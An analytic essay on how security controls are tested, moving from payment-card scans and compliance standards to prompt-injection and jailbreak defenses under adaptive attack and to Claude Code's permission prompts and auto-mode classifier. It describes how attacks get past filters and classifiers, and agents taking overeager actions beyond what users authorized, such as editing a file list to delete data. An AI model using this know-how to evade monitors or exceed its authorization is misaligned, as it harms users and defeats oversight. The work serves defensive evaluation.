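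In practice, the certificate covered flaws that a vendor could see from outside and was willing to require shops to fix. A scan can't check how a shop stores card numbers, which matters a lot for preventing their theft. The questionnaire is supposed to cover such things, but a scanner can verify the answers to only 31 of the 340 questions in its most comprehensive version.

Rahaman and colleagues also ran a gentler scan of 1,203 real websites that take card payments, and found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have lost them their certification. This figure overstates the danger, because the most common flaw, found on 63% of the sites, was a missing check on scripts loaded from other websites, which the researchers rated as medium severity. Fewer sites sent sensitive information unencrypted (14%) or left a database port open to the internet (5%). The researchers also assumed, but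 couldn't confirm, that most of the sites had passed a scan, and they didn't measure how many lost card data.

### Gaps in the standards themselves

Stricter vendors would help only as far as the standard itself is sound. In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) read three US standards line by line (the payment-card standard and those for federal tax records and the electric grid) and noted what could go wrong at an organization that followed them to the letter.

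Researchers found 148 problems in security standards. The payment-card standard, for instance, left passwords out of its definition of sensitive login data. The tax standard still required passwords to expire, which the researchers thought forced organizations into a worse decision than they might have made on their own.

Four outside experts reviewed 49 of the 148 problems. They confirmed 36, judged 10 plausible and rejected 3. These proportions don't carry over to the other 99 problems, because Stevens and colleagues picked many of the most serious ones for review. The reviewers confirmed 35 of the 40 problems they saw from the tax and payment-card standards, but only 1 of 9 from the grid standard. The grid reviewer had helped write many of the grid standards, which might have made him lenient, but he also knew of related standards that cover some of the gaps.

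### Why weak controls survive

Organizations keep paying for these controls, despite how little they do, partly because auditors focus on what is easy to check. All four experts had seen auditors use the standards as line-by-line checklists. The tax standard, for example, requires someone to check every third piece of discarded storage media to make sure it was destroyed. That rule is simple to audit, but it treats a disk with a few records the same as one with millions.

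Training completion is a similar measure. In an average month of the San Diego trial, 83.7% of employees were up to date with their annual course. A hospital can easily report that number to a regulator, even though the trial found no sign that taking the course recently made people less likely to click.

Buyers also have trouble telling good security from bad. Two vendors in the payment-card study used the same scanning system, but one charged six times as much as the other. Even merchants who could tell the difference might prefer a lenient vendor, because they need a certificate to keep doing business with their banks and a strict scan means more work. Rahaman and colleagues note that a rigorous vendor might lose customers for this reason.

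The council can counter this pressure by warning vendors or removing them from its approved list, and it told the researchers that it routinely does so. But it acts on feedback from the vendors' customers, and a merchant who got an easy pass has little reason to complain.

Managers may also keep a weak control to avoid blame. If a security manager cancels phishing training because it barely works, and someone later breaks in with a phishing email, everybody will ask about the canceled training first. A manager who kept the training can reply that they did what every other company does. Keeping it can be sensible for the manager even if it wastes the staff's time.

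The law can strengthen this incentive. *NIST's Software Un-Standards* (Choi, 2025) describes a 2018 Ohio law that shields businesses from liability for data breaches if they have adopted suitable security controls, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. This gives companies a good reason to adopt recognized controls, including useful ones, but much less reason to find out which of them work.

Some rules even discourage extra effort. Under the payment-card standard, auditors made certain additional checks only if a company had installed automated monitoring, so a company could avoid failing those checks by not installing it. The grid expert described a similar problem with fines, which can reach $1 million a day. Grid operators can be fined for violations they report themselves, so one that looks harder for weaknesses may be fined for what it finds.

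A vendor, an auditor and a manager can each honestly do their job as the rules define it and together produce what Schneier calls security theater.

### Controls that work better, and the case for minimum standards

The evidence against training doesn't extend to security controls in general. Ho and colleagues suggest spending the training money on technical measures instead, such as hardware security keys or password managers that fill in a password only on the correct website. They didn't test these measures, but there's good reason to expect more from them, because they can still protect an employee who has fallen for the email and opened a convincing fake site.

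Some direct evidence also supports multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. It protected only five accounts in the New York study, but those accounts faced real attacks, which neither the phishing trial nor the payment-card tests measured.

The type of second step matters, however. NIST warns that codes sent to a phone don't resist phishing, and a victim who types a password into a fake site may well type the code too. NIST also no longer accepts prompts that only ask users to compare two codes and tap "approve", because attackers can send repeated requests until somebody approves one to make them stop. (Habitual approval is also a problem for AI permission prompts.) A company that ticks "multi-factor authentication" on a checklist could be using either of these methods.

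Patching, or installing fixes for known flaws, also acts directly on a route that attackers of all kinds use. It can create new risks, as Schneier's fourth step would suggest. Stevens and colleagues mention a software update that led to the shutdown of a nuclear power plant in March 2008, and they criticize the grid standard for not requiring operators to test patches first. This supports testing patches rather than leaving known flaws open.

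Employees can also help without all being careful, because a company may need only a few of them to notice a phishing campaign, even though an attacker needs only one to click. Lain and colleagues found that staff who reported suspicious emails helped their company quickly detect new phishing campaigns, with a manageable amount of extra work, and kept reporting over long periods.

Some evidence does favor training. Ho and colleagues cite research by Kweon and colleagues, who found that among 7,089 organizations in Korea, those whose staff spent more time on training had fewer security incidents. Incidents are the right outcome to measure, but organizations that invest in training probably do other things better too, so I would put more weight on the randomized trials.

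The best defense of certification is that it sets a minimum. *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) describes compliance programs in sectors such as electricity and healthcare as a baseline that organizations supplement with other measures. By that standard, the payment-card scans look somewhat better. The deliberately flawed shop started with a database that anyone on the internet could log into with a default account, and that access was closed before the shop passed with each of the six vendors. A small shop with no security staff might never have noticed the problem, so the weakest firms probably benefit most. Still, the payment-card study didn't compare real shops before and after certification, so it can't show how large this benefit is.

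A minimum standard is also less useful if organizations treat it as enough. New York City Cyber Command had additional controls that covered some gaps in the tax standard, such as a board that reviews every request to change a system. But the grid expert had audited some facilities that did only what their standard required. At such facilities, any gap in the standard stays open until someone fixes the standard, which can be slow. Stevens and colleagues tried nine times over three months to report their findings to the US tax authority and received only automated replies. The payment-card council did follow their recommendation to extend its rules to cover a company's whole network.

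## Prompt-injection and jailbreak filters tested on fixed attack lists

Tests of AI filters, like the payment-card scans, are often easy to run but leave out much of the danger. Researchers and vendors usually collect attacks that worked on earlier models, replay them against a new defense, and report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempted attacks that reach their goal. Using a fixed list makes products easy to compare, but an attacker can study a new defense and change the attack to get past it. A defense can therefore stop every attack on the list and still fail against almost every attack from someone who adapts.

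In such a case the vendor may have named the right actor, route and harm, and still be wrong about the conditions of use.

### How the defenses work

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) divides published defenses into four families. A convenient example for most of them is a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs, one of which contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate.

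- Added instructions: the developer adds text to the prompt. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text, in this case the CV, so that the model treats it as data and not as instructions. Prompt sandwiching repeats the recruiter's request after the CV, so that the model doesn't lose track of it. Both are meant for prompt injection. A third method, RPO, uses automated search to find wording that makes a model refuse harmful requests, so it addresses jailbreaks.
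- Training on known attacks: the developer trains the model on examples of attacks until it handles them safely. Circuit Breakers does this for jailbreaks, and StruQ and MetaSecAlign do it for prompt injection.
- Filter models: a separate model, usually a small one, reads what goes into or comes out of the main model and blocks anything it classifies as an attack. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor work this way. Vendors offer such filters against jailbreaks, prompt injection or both.
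- Hidden-marker checks: these rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the CV. If the key doesn't come back, the CV has probably taken control of the model. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the recruiter's. If the agent tries to approve the candidate in both runs, the order must have come from the CV. Both target prompt injection.

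All four families are designed to make the model ignore an attack or to catch it in time. If they fail, they do not limit what the model can do next.

### Twelve defenses against adaptive attackers

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 of these defenses. The developers of most of the 12 had reported attack success rates near zero.

Every attack in the study followed the same loop: propose candidate texts, score how close each comes to the goal, keep the best, and use them to write the next batch. The researchers ran this loop in four ways. The first uses the target model's internals to calculate which small changes to the text would help. The second trains an attacking model by rewarding it for progress. The third has a language model rewrite the most promising earlier attempts. The fourth uses people, more than 500 of whom joined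 an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses. MetaSecAlign had reported an attack success rate of 2%, but the rewriting search succeeded 96% of the time against it. For spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, the rate rose from as low as 1% on a fixed list to above 95%. Among the filter models, PIGuard had the lowest attack success rate, at 71%.

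In each cell below, the first number is the success rate of one fixed attack template, and the second is the share of scenarios in which the search found a working attack.

| Model | No added defense | Spotlighting | PIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% → 100% | 28% → 99% | 0% → 71% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% → 75% | 0% → 47% | 0% → 49% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% → 100% | 28% → 99% | 1% → 61% |
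| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% → 96% | 1% → 99% | 0% → 64% |

The 1% rate for spotlighting comes from MetaSecAlign, whose developers had already trained it against injection. It let through only 5% of attacks with no added defense. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, spotlighting lowered the fixed-list rate only from 30% to 28%. So the 1% was mostly due to the model's training, and spotlighting did little even against the fixed list, which is the easier test.

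The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defense, so a vendor could put any product in front of the model, even one that did nothing, and truthfully report an attack success rate of 0%.

PIGuard gave some protection even against a strong adaptive attacker, cutting the search's success by about a third on all four models. But it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%, so some of the protection may come simply from blocking work.

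Two features of the test favored the attacker. The search could make up to 800 attempts per scenario, while the fixed template is a single text, so part of the gap comes from the number of tries. Successful searches typically needed between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the model and defense. Against the filter models, the search also received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which few real attackers would get. Nasr and colleagues defend generous assumptions like these as standard in security, where a defense should hold even against someone who knows how it works. This is a fair test of whether a defense can be broken, but it doesn't show how often someone will break it.

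The contest suggests that people are still better attackers than the 2025 software. On the 29 scenarios that both groups attacked, at least one participant succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. Most submissions failed, and some defenses greatly lowered the success rate. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions worked without MELON and 0.4% with it. But in another, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share that worked rose from 9.3% to 23.8% when PromptGuard was on. These comparisons are rough because participants varied widely in skill, but even a 0.4% success rate can be enough for an attacker who needs only one success.

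### What a rate limit seemed to cure

Maiorano's test of imitation chat services shows a different kind of error, in which a defense gets credit for stopping attacks it never examined. The refusal filter alone cut the scanner's findings from 40 to 25, and usage limits alone cut them to 6. No findings remained with the full setup, which combined the two, required a login to see the list of tools, and removed credentials from replies.

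The 6 is surprising because the limits on use have nothing to do with jailbreaks. They capped the length of replies, restricted which models a visitor could call, and allowed five requests a second from one address. Yet all 12 jailbreak findings disappeared, along with every leak of private data or hidden instructions, leaving only the findings about unprotected tools.

The rate limit that had stopped the leak of sensitive data also blocked the other probes, because the scanner sent everything from one address, some of it in bursts. Once the scanner exceeded five requests in a second, the service answered every request with an error, including single-message jailbreaks that happened to come next. The scanner recorded each of these jailbreaks as a failed attack.

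A separate test with 60 attack templates had the same problem at first. The two setups with a rate limit appeared to block 98% to 100% of attacks. When Maiorano added a short pause between requests, as a patient attacker could, the setup with only usage limits blocked none, and the full setup blocked 10% of the original attacks and 2% of the reworded ones.

In the same test, the refusal filter blocked only 20% of jailbreaks in the larger set, and 5% after rewording. It blocked 25% of leaks of hidden instructions, and none after rewording. These are the drops of 15 and 25 percentage points mentioned earlier. The filter's perfect score came from a list of six jailbreak probes, five of which used tricks that its patterns were written to catch.

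The samples are small, because the 20% is 4 attacks out of 20 and the 25% is 2 out of 8. The synthetic services also had no language model behind them. Maiorano put a real model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, behind the full set of defenses, and the block rates stayed the same. But the scoring counted only one stock phrase or an error code as a block, so a refusal in Gemini's own words would not have counted. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well Gemini resists attacks.

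### Current models

Old attack lists are now a poor test of the leading models, because these models pass nearly all of them. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* reran several well-known published attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and all 40 attempts failed. *AutoDojo* (2026) found that a fixed attack worked on Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time without any defense, so any defense added to that model starts with an attack success rate near zero. *PIArena* (2026) reports that defenses that work on one benchmark often fail on others, so even a different fixed list can expose a weak defense.

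The industry has responded partly by organizing live attacks. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recurring public contest, built by the security company Gray Swan with the UK AI Security Institute and major developers, in which people try to make agents leak data, destroy files or send money. Participants can adapt their attacks during the contest, but a developer who replays those attacks on a later model is again testing against a fixed list.

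In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind report that fewer than 1% of attacks carried over from the contest succeed against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. They then had 16 cooperating AI agents search for new attacks in 100 scenarios, with up to 320 queries each. In one scenario, the model is booking a tutoring session and the attacker has to make it record a particular set of vital signs in a health app.

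Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model tested, held out in 87% of scenarios after 150 queries and 66% after all 320. Three leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, held out in 1%. The results also depended heavily on the attacker. When the attacking agents ran on older Gemini models, Gemini 4 Argon held out in every scenario for 150 queries, so a tester using only those attackers would have found no failures up to that point. When the strongest attackers could reuse what had worked in earlier scenarios, the share in which the older Gemini 3.8 Flash held out fell from 35% to 5%.

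Kurakin and colleagues turned off the defenses outside the model and used harmless goals, so that a model couldn't pass just by recognizing something dangerous. Real products may do better than the tested models for both reasons. The researchers reply that an attacker can combine harmless steps into a harmful act. For example, a ransomware attack can be made from the routine steps of listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals.

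OpenAI has changed how it trains models as well as how it tests them. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model that learns alongside the models it attacks, so the training examples get harder as those models improve. This addresses the main weakness of training on known attacks. GPT-5.6, trained with GPT-Red's help, resisted every attack from the 2025 contest, and in a new exercise under the same rules GPT-Red's success rate stayed below 4%.

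That is a big improvement on earlier OpenAI models, but the attacker in the new exercise had also helped train GPT-5.6, and a different attacker might find other weaknesses. On harder attacks and scenarios that OpenAI had kept out of training, GPT-5.6's resistance rate ranged from just over 50% to 89%. Wallace and colleagues call robustness "far from solved".

Other results from 2026 vary widely by model. In *Agent Against Agent* (2026), an automated attacker with ten attempts succeeded in 3% to 5% of scenarios against Claude Opus 4.5 and 93% against DeepSeek-V4-Pro on one of the two benchmarks. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that three Anthropic models resisted most jailbreak attacks, and that most of the successful attacks were adaptive. Some defenses from the 2025 study also did badly again. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via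 Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) measured attack success rates of up to 50% against a group that included PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, which had looked strong on fixed attacks.

An adaptive test that finds no successful attacks can also mislead. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that two earlier trained attackers never succeed against leading models, and so never get the reward they need to improve. *RAISED* (2026) presents a new defense and reports that an adaptive attacker failed against it for the same reason. The paper does not count this failure as evidence of robustness, and claims only that the defense works against fixed attacks. A buyer can rely on such a claim because it specifies the conditions under which the defense was tested.

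### The case for keeping filters

Nasr and colleagues broke every filter they tested, but they still recommend detectors as a limited part of a larger defense, because detectors are easy to add and block some unsophisticated attacks. Many attackers will paste in an attack they found online and move on if it fails.

A filter's value depends on which attackers cause the harm. Suppose that 95% of attacks on a company are copied from public lists and the other 5% come from adaptive attackers. A filter that stops all of the copied attacks and a tenth of the adaptive ones blocks 95.5% of attacks. But if the adaptive attackers target the payroll and account for half of the expected harm, the filter prevents only 55% of the harm. These numbers are invented, and none of the studies above measured how much of the harm each group causes, which a company would need to know before deciding how much to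 rely on a filter.

Defenders of filters also argue that several imperfect layers can add up to a strong defense. For two layers, the chance that an attack gets through is

$$P(\text{through both}) = p_1 \times p_{2 \mid 1}$$

where $p_1$ is the chance of passing the first layer and $p_{2 \mid 1}$ is the chance of passing the second after passing the first. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% if their mistakes are unrelated, but 10% if they miss the same ones. An adaptive attacker looks for exactly the texts that both miss. In the 2025 study, attacks kept getting through combinations of several detectors. Many successful texts looked like ordinary office instructions, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also block a lot of real mail.

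VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures on how much added safeguards helped Claude Opus 4.6 resist attacks. When the model operated a computer through its screen, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without the safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. That reduction is useful, but it hardly justifies letting the model handle hostile web pages unsupervised. In a restricted coding environment, the same attack failed all 200 times without added safeguards, so the setting mattered more than the safeguards did.

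The major developers now make fairly modest claims about their filters. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) of Google's security team writes that prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". Google keeps a catalog of known attacks, generates variants of them, and runs the variants with each defense on and off. This tests a defense much better than replaying an old list, and the on-off comparison would expose a filter that contributes nothing. But variants of known attacks are a weaker test than an opponent trying to get past the defense, so Google also uses human and automated attackers to find new attacks. Anthropic likewise describes its classifiers as one part of a broader set of safeguards that includes access controls, safety training and monitoring.

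David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, is more skeptical. The post argues that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection, warns against filters that block known bad phrases, and advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. It recommends logging what the model does, because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack and the failed attempts may show up in the logs. This should help against anyone who has to practice on the live system. But before GPT-Red tricked an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office into cutting a price to 50 cents, it practiced on a simulation of the machine, and such practice leaves nothing in the target's logs.

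The agency's main advice is to limit the system's actions with ordinary software that doesn't depend on the model's judgment. This approach, called containment, restricts what an agent can reach or change, even when the agent errs or is deceived. One simple rule is that a model reading an outsider's text should have no more privileges than that outsider.

Some evidence supports this approach. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine setups with more than 20,000 adaptive attacks aimed at extracting secrets. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. When ordinary code checked each reply, no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks. Nasr and colleagues excluded agents that commit to a plan before reading any untrusted text from their tests, because the attacks were bound to fail against such agents in most scenarios.

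These measures have limits too. A check on replies doesn't stop an agent from deleting files, and an agent with a fixed plan can't do jobs where the next step depends on what it reads. Containment could stop the hidden text in the doctored CV from making the model send emails or open other candidates' files, but not from raising the candidate's score, because the model has to read the CV to score it.

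## Claude Code's permission prompts and the automated check that replaced them

Some safeguards check what an agent is about to do instead of what it reads. The simplest is a permission prompt, which shows the user a proposed action and waits for approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked before every file change and shell command (a typed instruction to the computer), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic has since handed most of these decisions to an automated check called auto mode, which became the default on several subscription plans in August 2026. By November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

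Researchers have tested both the prompts and their replacement, auto mode. Auto mode missed between 0% and 81% of dangerous actions, depending on the threat and the test.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Anthropic attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people who face one prompt after another stop paying attention to what they approve.

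A high approval rate doesn't prove this, because if 97% of the actions were safe, a perfectly careful user would approve 97% of them. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that they look harder at plans than at commands. But people may reject a plan because they want something else. Stronger evidence is that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts.

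Many developers also say they don't read permission requests carefully. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skim them, and 21% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests."

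Reviewing code carefully doesn't seem to make developers much more careful about approving actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, of whom 64% often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% did. Developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way (70%, against 43% of those who knew of none), even after the researchers adjusted for how much they used agents. Telling users about the dangers is therefore unlikely to fix the problem.

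Even an attentive user may not learn enough from the prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, or of flaws that would let them do so. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of these. In 80 cases the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few reports involved both). For example, a prompt for the command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets any code in that script run, and the prompt doesn't show which files would change.

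### A planted dangerous command

To compare people with auto mode, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the research vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no damage. The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

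Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop is fairly direct evidence of approval fatigue, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking through them quickly from the start.

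The artificial setting probably made people look worse. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and would have lost nothing if a test machine had been wiped. They did know that someone was evaluating them, though not on what. A developer with a real customer database at stake would presumably be more careful, but it's hard to say by how much.

The choice of command also favored auto mode, because a clearly dangerous command is the easiest kind for an automated check to recognize. The 89% is much weaker evidence of how auto mode would handle a command that is dangerous only because the files it deletes belong to a colleague.

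People did far better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), where 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of those actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading recent bank transactions. Participants who approved each action individually, from a plain-language description, blocked about 60% of those seven and allowed 94% of the actions the task required.

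Plain language may explain part of the difference, but so may the number of prompts, since 18 is too few to tire most people. Participants also had good reason to stay alert because more than a third of the actions were out of bounds. The experiment shows that people can supervise an agent reasonably well under favorable conditions, but a developer facing hundreds of shell commands doesn't have those conditions.

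Yan also tested whether people could avoid repeated prompts by setting rules in advance. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the out-of-bounds actions they were asked about. Overall, this group blocked about 40% of such actions, a smaller share than people without rules blocked.

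### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's design for auto mode sorts actions by how much damage they could do:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as those that read and search files, run immediately. Users can add their own rules for what to allow, but auto mode suspends any it recognizes as broad enough to let arbitrary code run.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check. Anthropic's reason is that users can review them through version control, which keeps earlier versions of the files.
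3. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, goes to a classifier, a separate model that decides whether to allow the action. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans toward blocking.
4. If the first stage objects, a second stage looks at the same material again and reasons about it before deciding.
5. If the second stage also objects, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system hands the decision back to a person.

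The second stage reduces false alarms. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But the second stage also clears some dangerous actions that the first had caught.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the actions Claude proposes. It doesn't receive Claude's explanations, which might lead it to approve something it shouldn't, or the results that tools return, which might contain an attacker's instructions. Leaving these out makes the classifier harder to manipulate, but also removes facts it sometimes needs. If a user says "cancel my job" and Claude cancels job abc123, the classifier has no information about whose job that was. Anthropic accepted this limitation, but has since given the classifier a few more facts, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command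 would discard unsaved work.

A separate scan looks for injected instructions in web pages, files and other tool results before Claude reads them. It adds a warning to suspicious text instead of blocking it. An injection succeeds only if it gets past the scan, Claude acts on it, and the classifier allows the resulting action.

None of this does much about a dangerous request from the user. In a test for *Ajar* (2026), auto mode allowed every call that the user had requested in their own message. This is mostly the right behavior for a check on whether an agent has exceeded its instructions, but it does little to protect a user who pastes in a command from a website without reading it. The main exception is a category of actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. By August 2026, Anthropic had designed the classifier to refuse these even when the user asks for them.

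### Four causes of dangerous action

Anthropic published a threat model for auto mode that lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous:

- Overeager actions are harmful steps an agent takes while trying to help, beyond what its user authorized. For instance, it uses a password it happened to find.
- Honest mistakes happen when the agent misjudges what an action will affect, such as taking a shared resource for a test copy.
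- Prompt injection turns the agent toward an attacker's goal.
- A misaligned model pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice.

Anthropic tuned the classifier to the first two, because it had examples of them from its own testing. The company argues that the defense still works against the others, since a block stops a dangerous action whatever caused it. This seems right for actions that look bad regardless of motive, such as sending passwords to a stranger's server, but less convincing for actions that look normal and are dangerous only because of their context.

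Public reports suggest that Anthropic's priorities were reasonable. Zhong and colleagues found that a wrong action by the model contributed to 130 of their 290 reports, and prompt injection to 21. The injection count is probably too low, because people notice a deleted folder sooner than a stolen key.

The table compares tests of auto mode on different threats. The last row comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study conducted independently of Anthropic. The other figures come from Anthropic and outside firms it worked with.

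| Threat | Test | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Overeager actions | 52 real cases from Anthropic staff | 17% |
| Data theft | 1,000 synthetic attempts | 5.7% |
| Attacks inserted into coding sessions | Apollo Research's tests, after fixes | 7% |
| Prompt injection | 72 scenarios, ten attempts at each | 0% |
| Ambiguous authorization | 142 actions beyond what the user allowed | 81% |

Auto mode did worse on overeager actions, which Anthropic tuned it for, than on data theft. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. A threat can remain hard to detect even when a check is tuned for it, and consent is often harder to judge than danger.

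The 17% is also uncertain because it represents only about nine misses in 52 cases. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they leave out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more context. Apollo then tested it again, including on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Among those unseen attacks, auto mode caught about half of the ones it had previously missed and missed about 2% of the ones it had previously caught. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but that average includes the attacks Anthropic had worked on. Anthropic warns against reading the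 7% as a miss rate for ordinary use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Actual harm is the right thing to measure, but users chose their own mode, and Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes systems. The manual sessions may therefore have had more opportunity to cause serious harm.

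### Why 720 attempts are not 720 tests

The most impressive figure is for prompt injection. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic commissioned, built 72 scenarios with hidden instructions meant to make an agent leak data, commit fraud or steal credentials, and ran each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode.

Running each of the 72 scenarios ten times is useful because a model's response varies from run to run. But all ten attempts use the same attack, so they provide little evidence of how the model would handle a different one.

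If none of $n$ independent tests succeeds, a common rule of thumb puts the highest plausible success rate (at 95% confidence) at

$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 720 independent tests, the limit would be about 0.4%. If all ten attempts at a scenario always turned out the same way, there would in effect be only 72 tests, and the limit would be about 4%. The right figure is somewhere in between, and it applies only to attacks similar to those in the 72 scenarios. Ji and colleagues handled the same problem in their own test by grouping all the actions that followed one request when they calculated their margin of error.

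The test also provides little evidence of how much auto mode contributed. With all permission checks turned off, the attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models only 0.09% of the time on average, or less than one success per 720 attempts, so a check that did nothing could easily have scored zero too. The attacks were stronger than that rate suggests, since they succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 19% of the time without a check and 5.8% of the time with OpenAI's equivalent of auto mode. But Trajectory Labs had optimized them against an older Claude model, so auto mode didn't face an adaptive attacker.

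Commenting on Anthropic's announcement in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) asked for more independent confirmation. Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack that usually got past auto mode (Willison, 2026, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*). A reader objected that this was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed malicious instructions from the website. Willison agreed and called it a "confused environment attack", in which the agent's surroundings lead to the harm.

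Rehberger's result is consistent with the 0 out of 720, because that test covered only injected instructions and Rehberger's attack didn't rely on them. Such attacks can still harm users.

### Breaking down the 81%

Ji and colleagues gave Claude Code 128 requests common in running software, such as canceling old computing jobs, deleting stored files or code branches, and restarting services. Many were vague about what the agent could touch. The researchers had a list of permitted targets for each request and counted an action as dangerous if it affected anything else. Claude Code attempted 253 actions that changed something, of which 142 were dangerous by this definition.

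| | Dangerous actions | Stopped | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits inside the project, never checked | 51 | 0 | 51 |
| Actions the classifier checked | 91 | 27 | 64 |
| Total | 142 | 27 | 115 |

The 81% figure is 115 misses out of 142. In the formula for how much harm a safeguard removes, the classifier checked 64% of the dangerous actions ($s$) and stopped 30% of those ($c$), or 19% overall. Both the actions it never checked and the ones it checked but failed to stop matter, but the second problem was bigger. Stopping every dangerous action it checked would have raised the overall rate to 64%, while checking every edit with the same accuracy would have raised it only to 30%.

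Of the 51 cases of unchecked edits, 49 came from one task, in which Claude was supposed to delete stored files. The test environment kept the list of those files inside the project folder. When Claude couldn't find the usual command for deleting them, it used the tool it had to edit the list directly, without trying to evade the check.

This undermines Anthropic's reason for skipping such edits. Version control makes it easy to undo a bad change to source code, but the effects of changing a file that controls live systems may be harder to undo. Many projects contain no such files, but a project that manages servers through configuration files may contain little else. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) notes that, as of October 2026, file operations that Claude Code already allowed inside the working folder still skipped the classifier.

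The classifier also blocked 22 of the 69 authorized actions it checked (32%), compared with 0.4% of harmless actions in Anthropic's own traffic. Claude completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission check.

Ji and colleagues say that their 81% miss rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed forbidden targets right next to permitted ones. The 17% came from ordinary work, where that is presumably rarer. A typical user shouldn't expect auto mode to miss four out of five dangerous actions, but someone who gives vague orders on a shared system might see a miss rate closer to 81% than to 17%.

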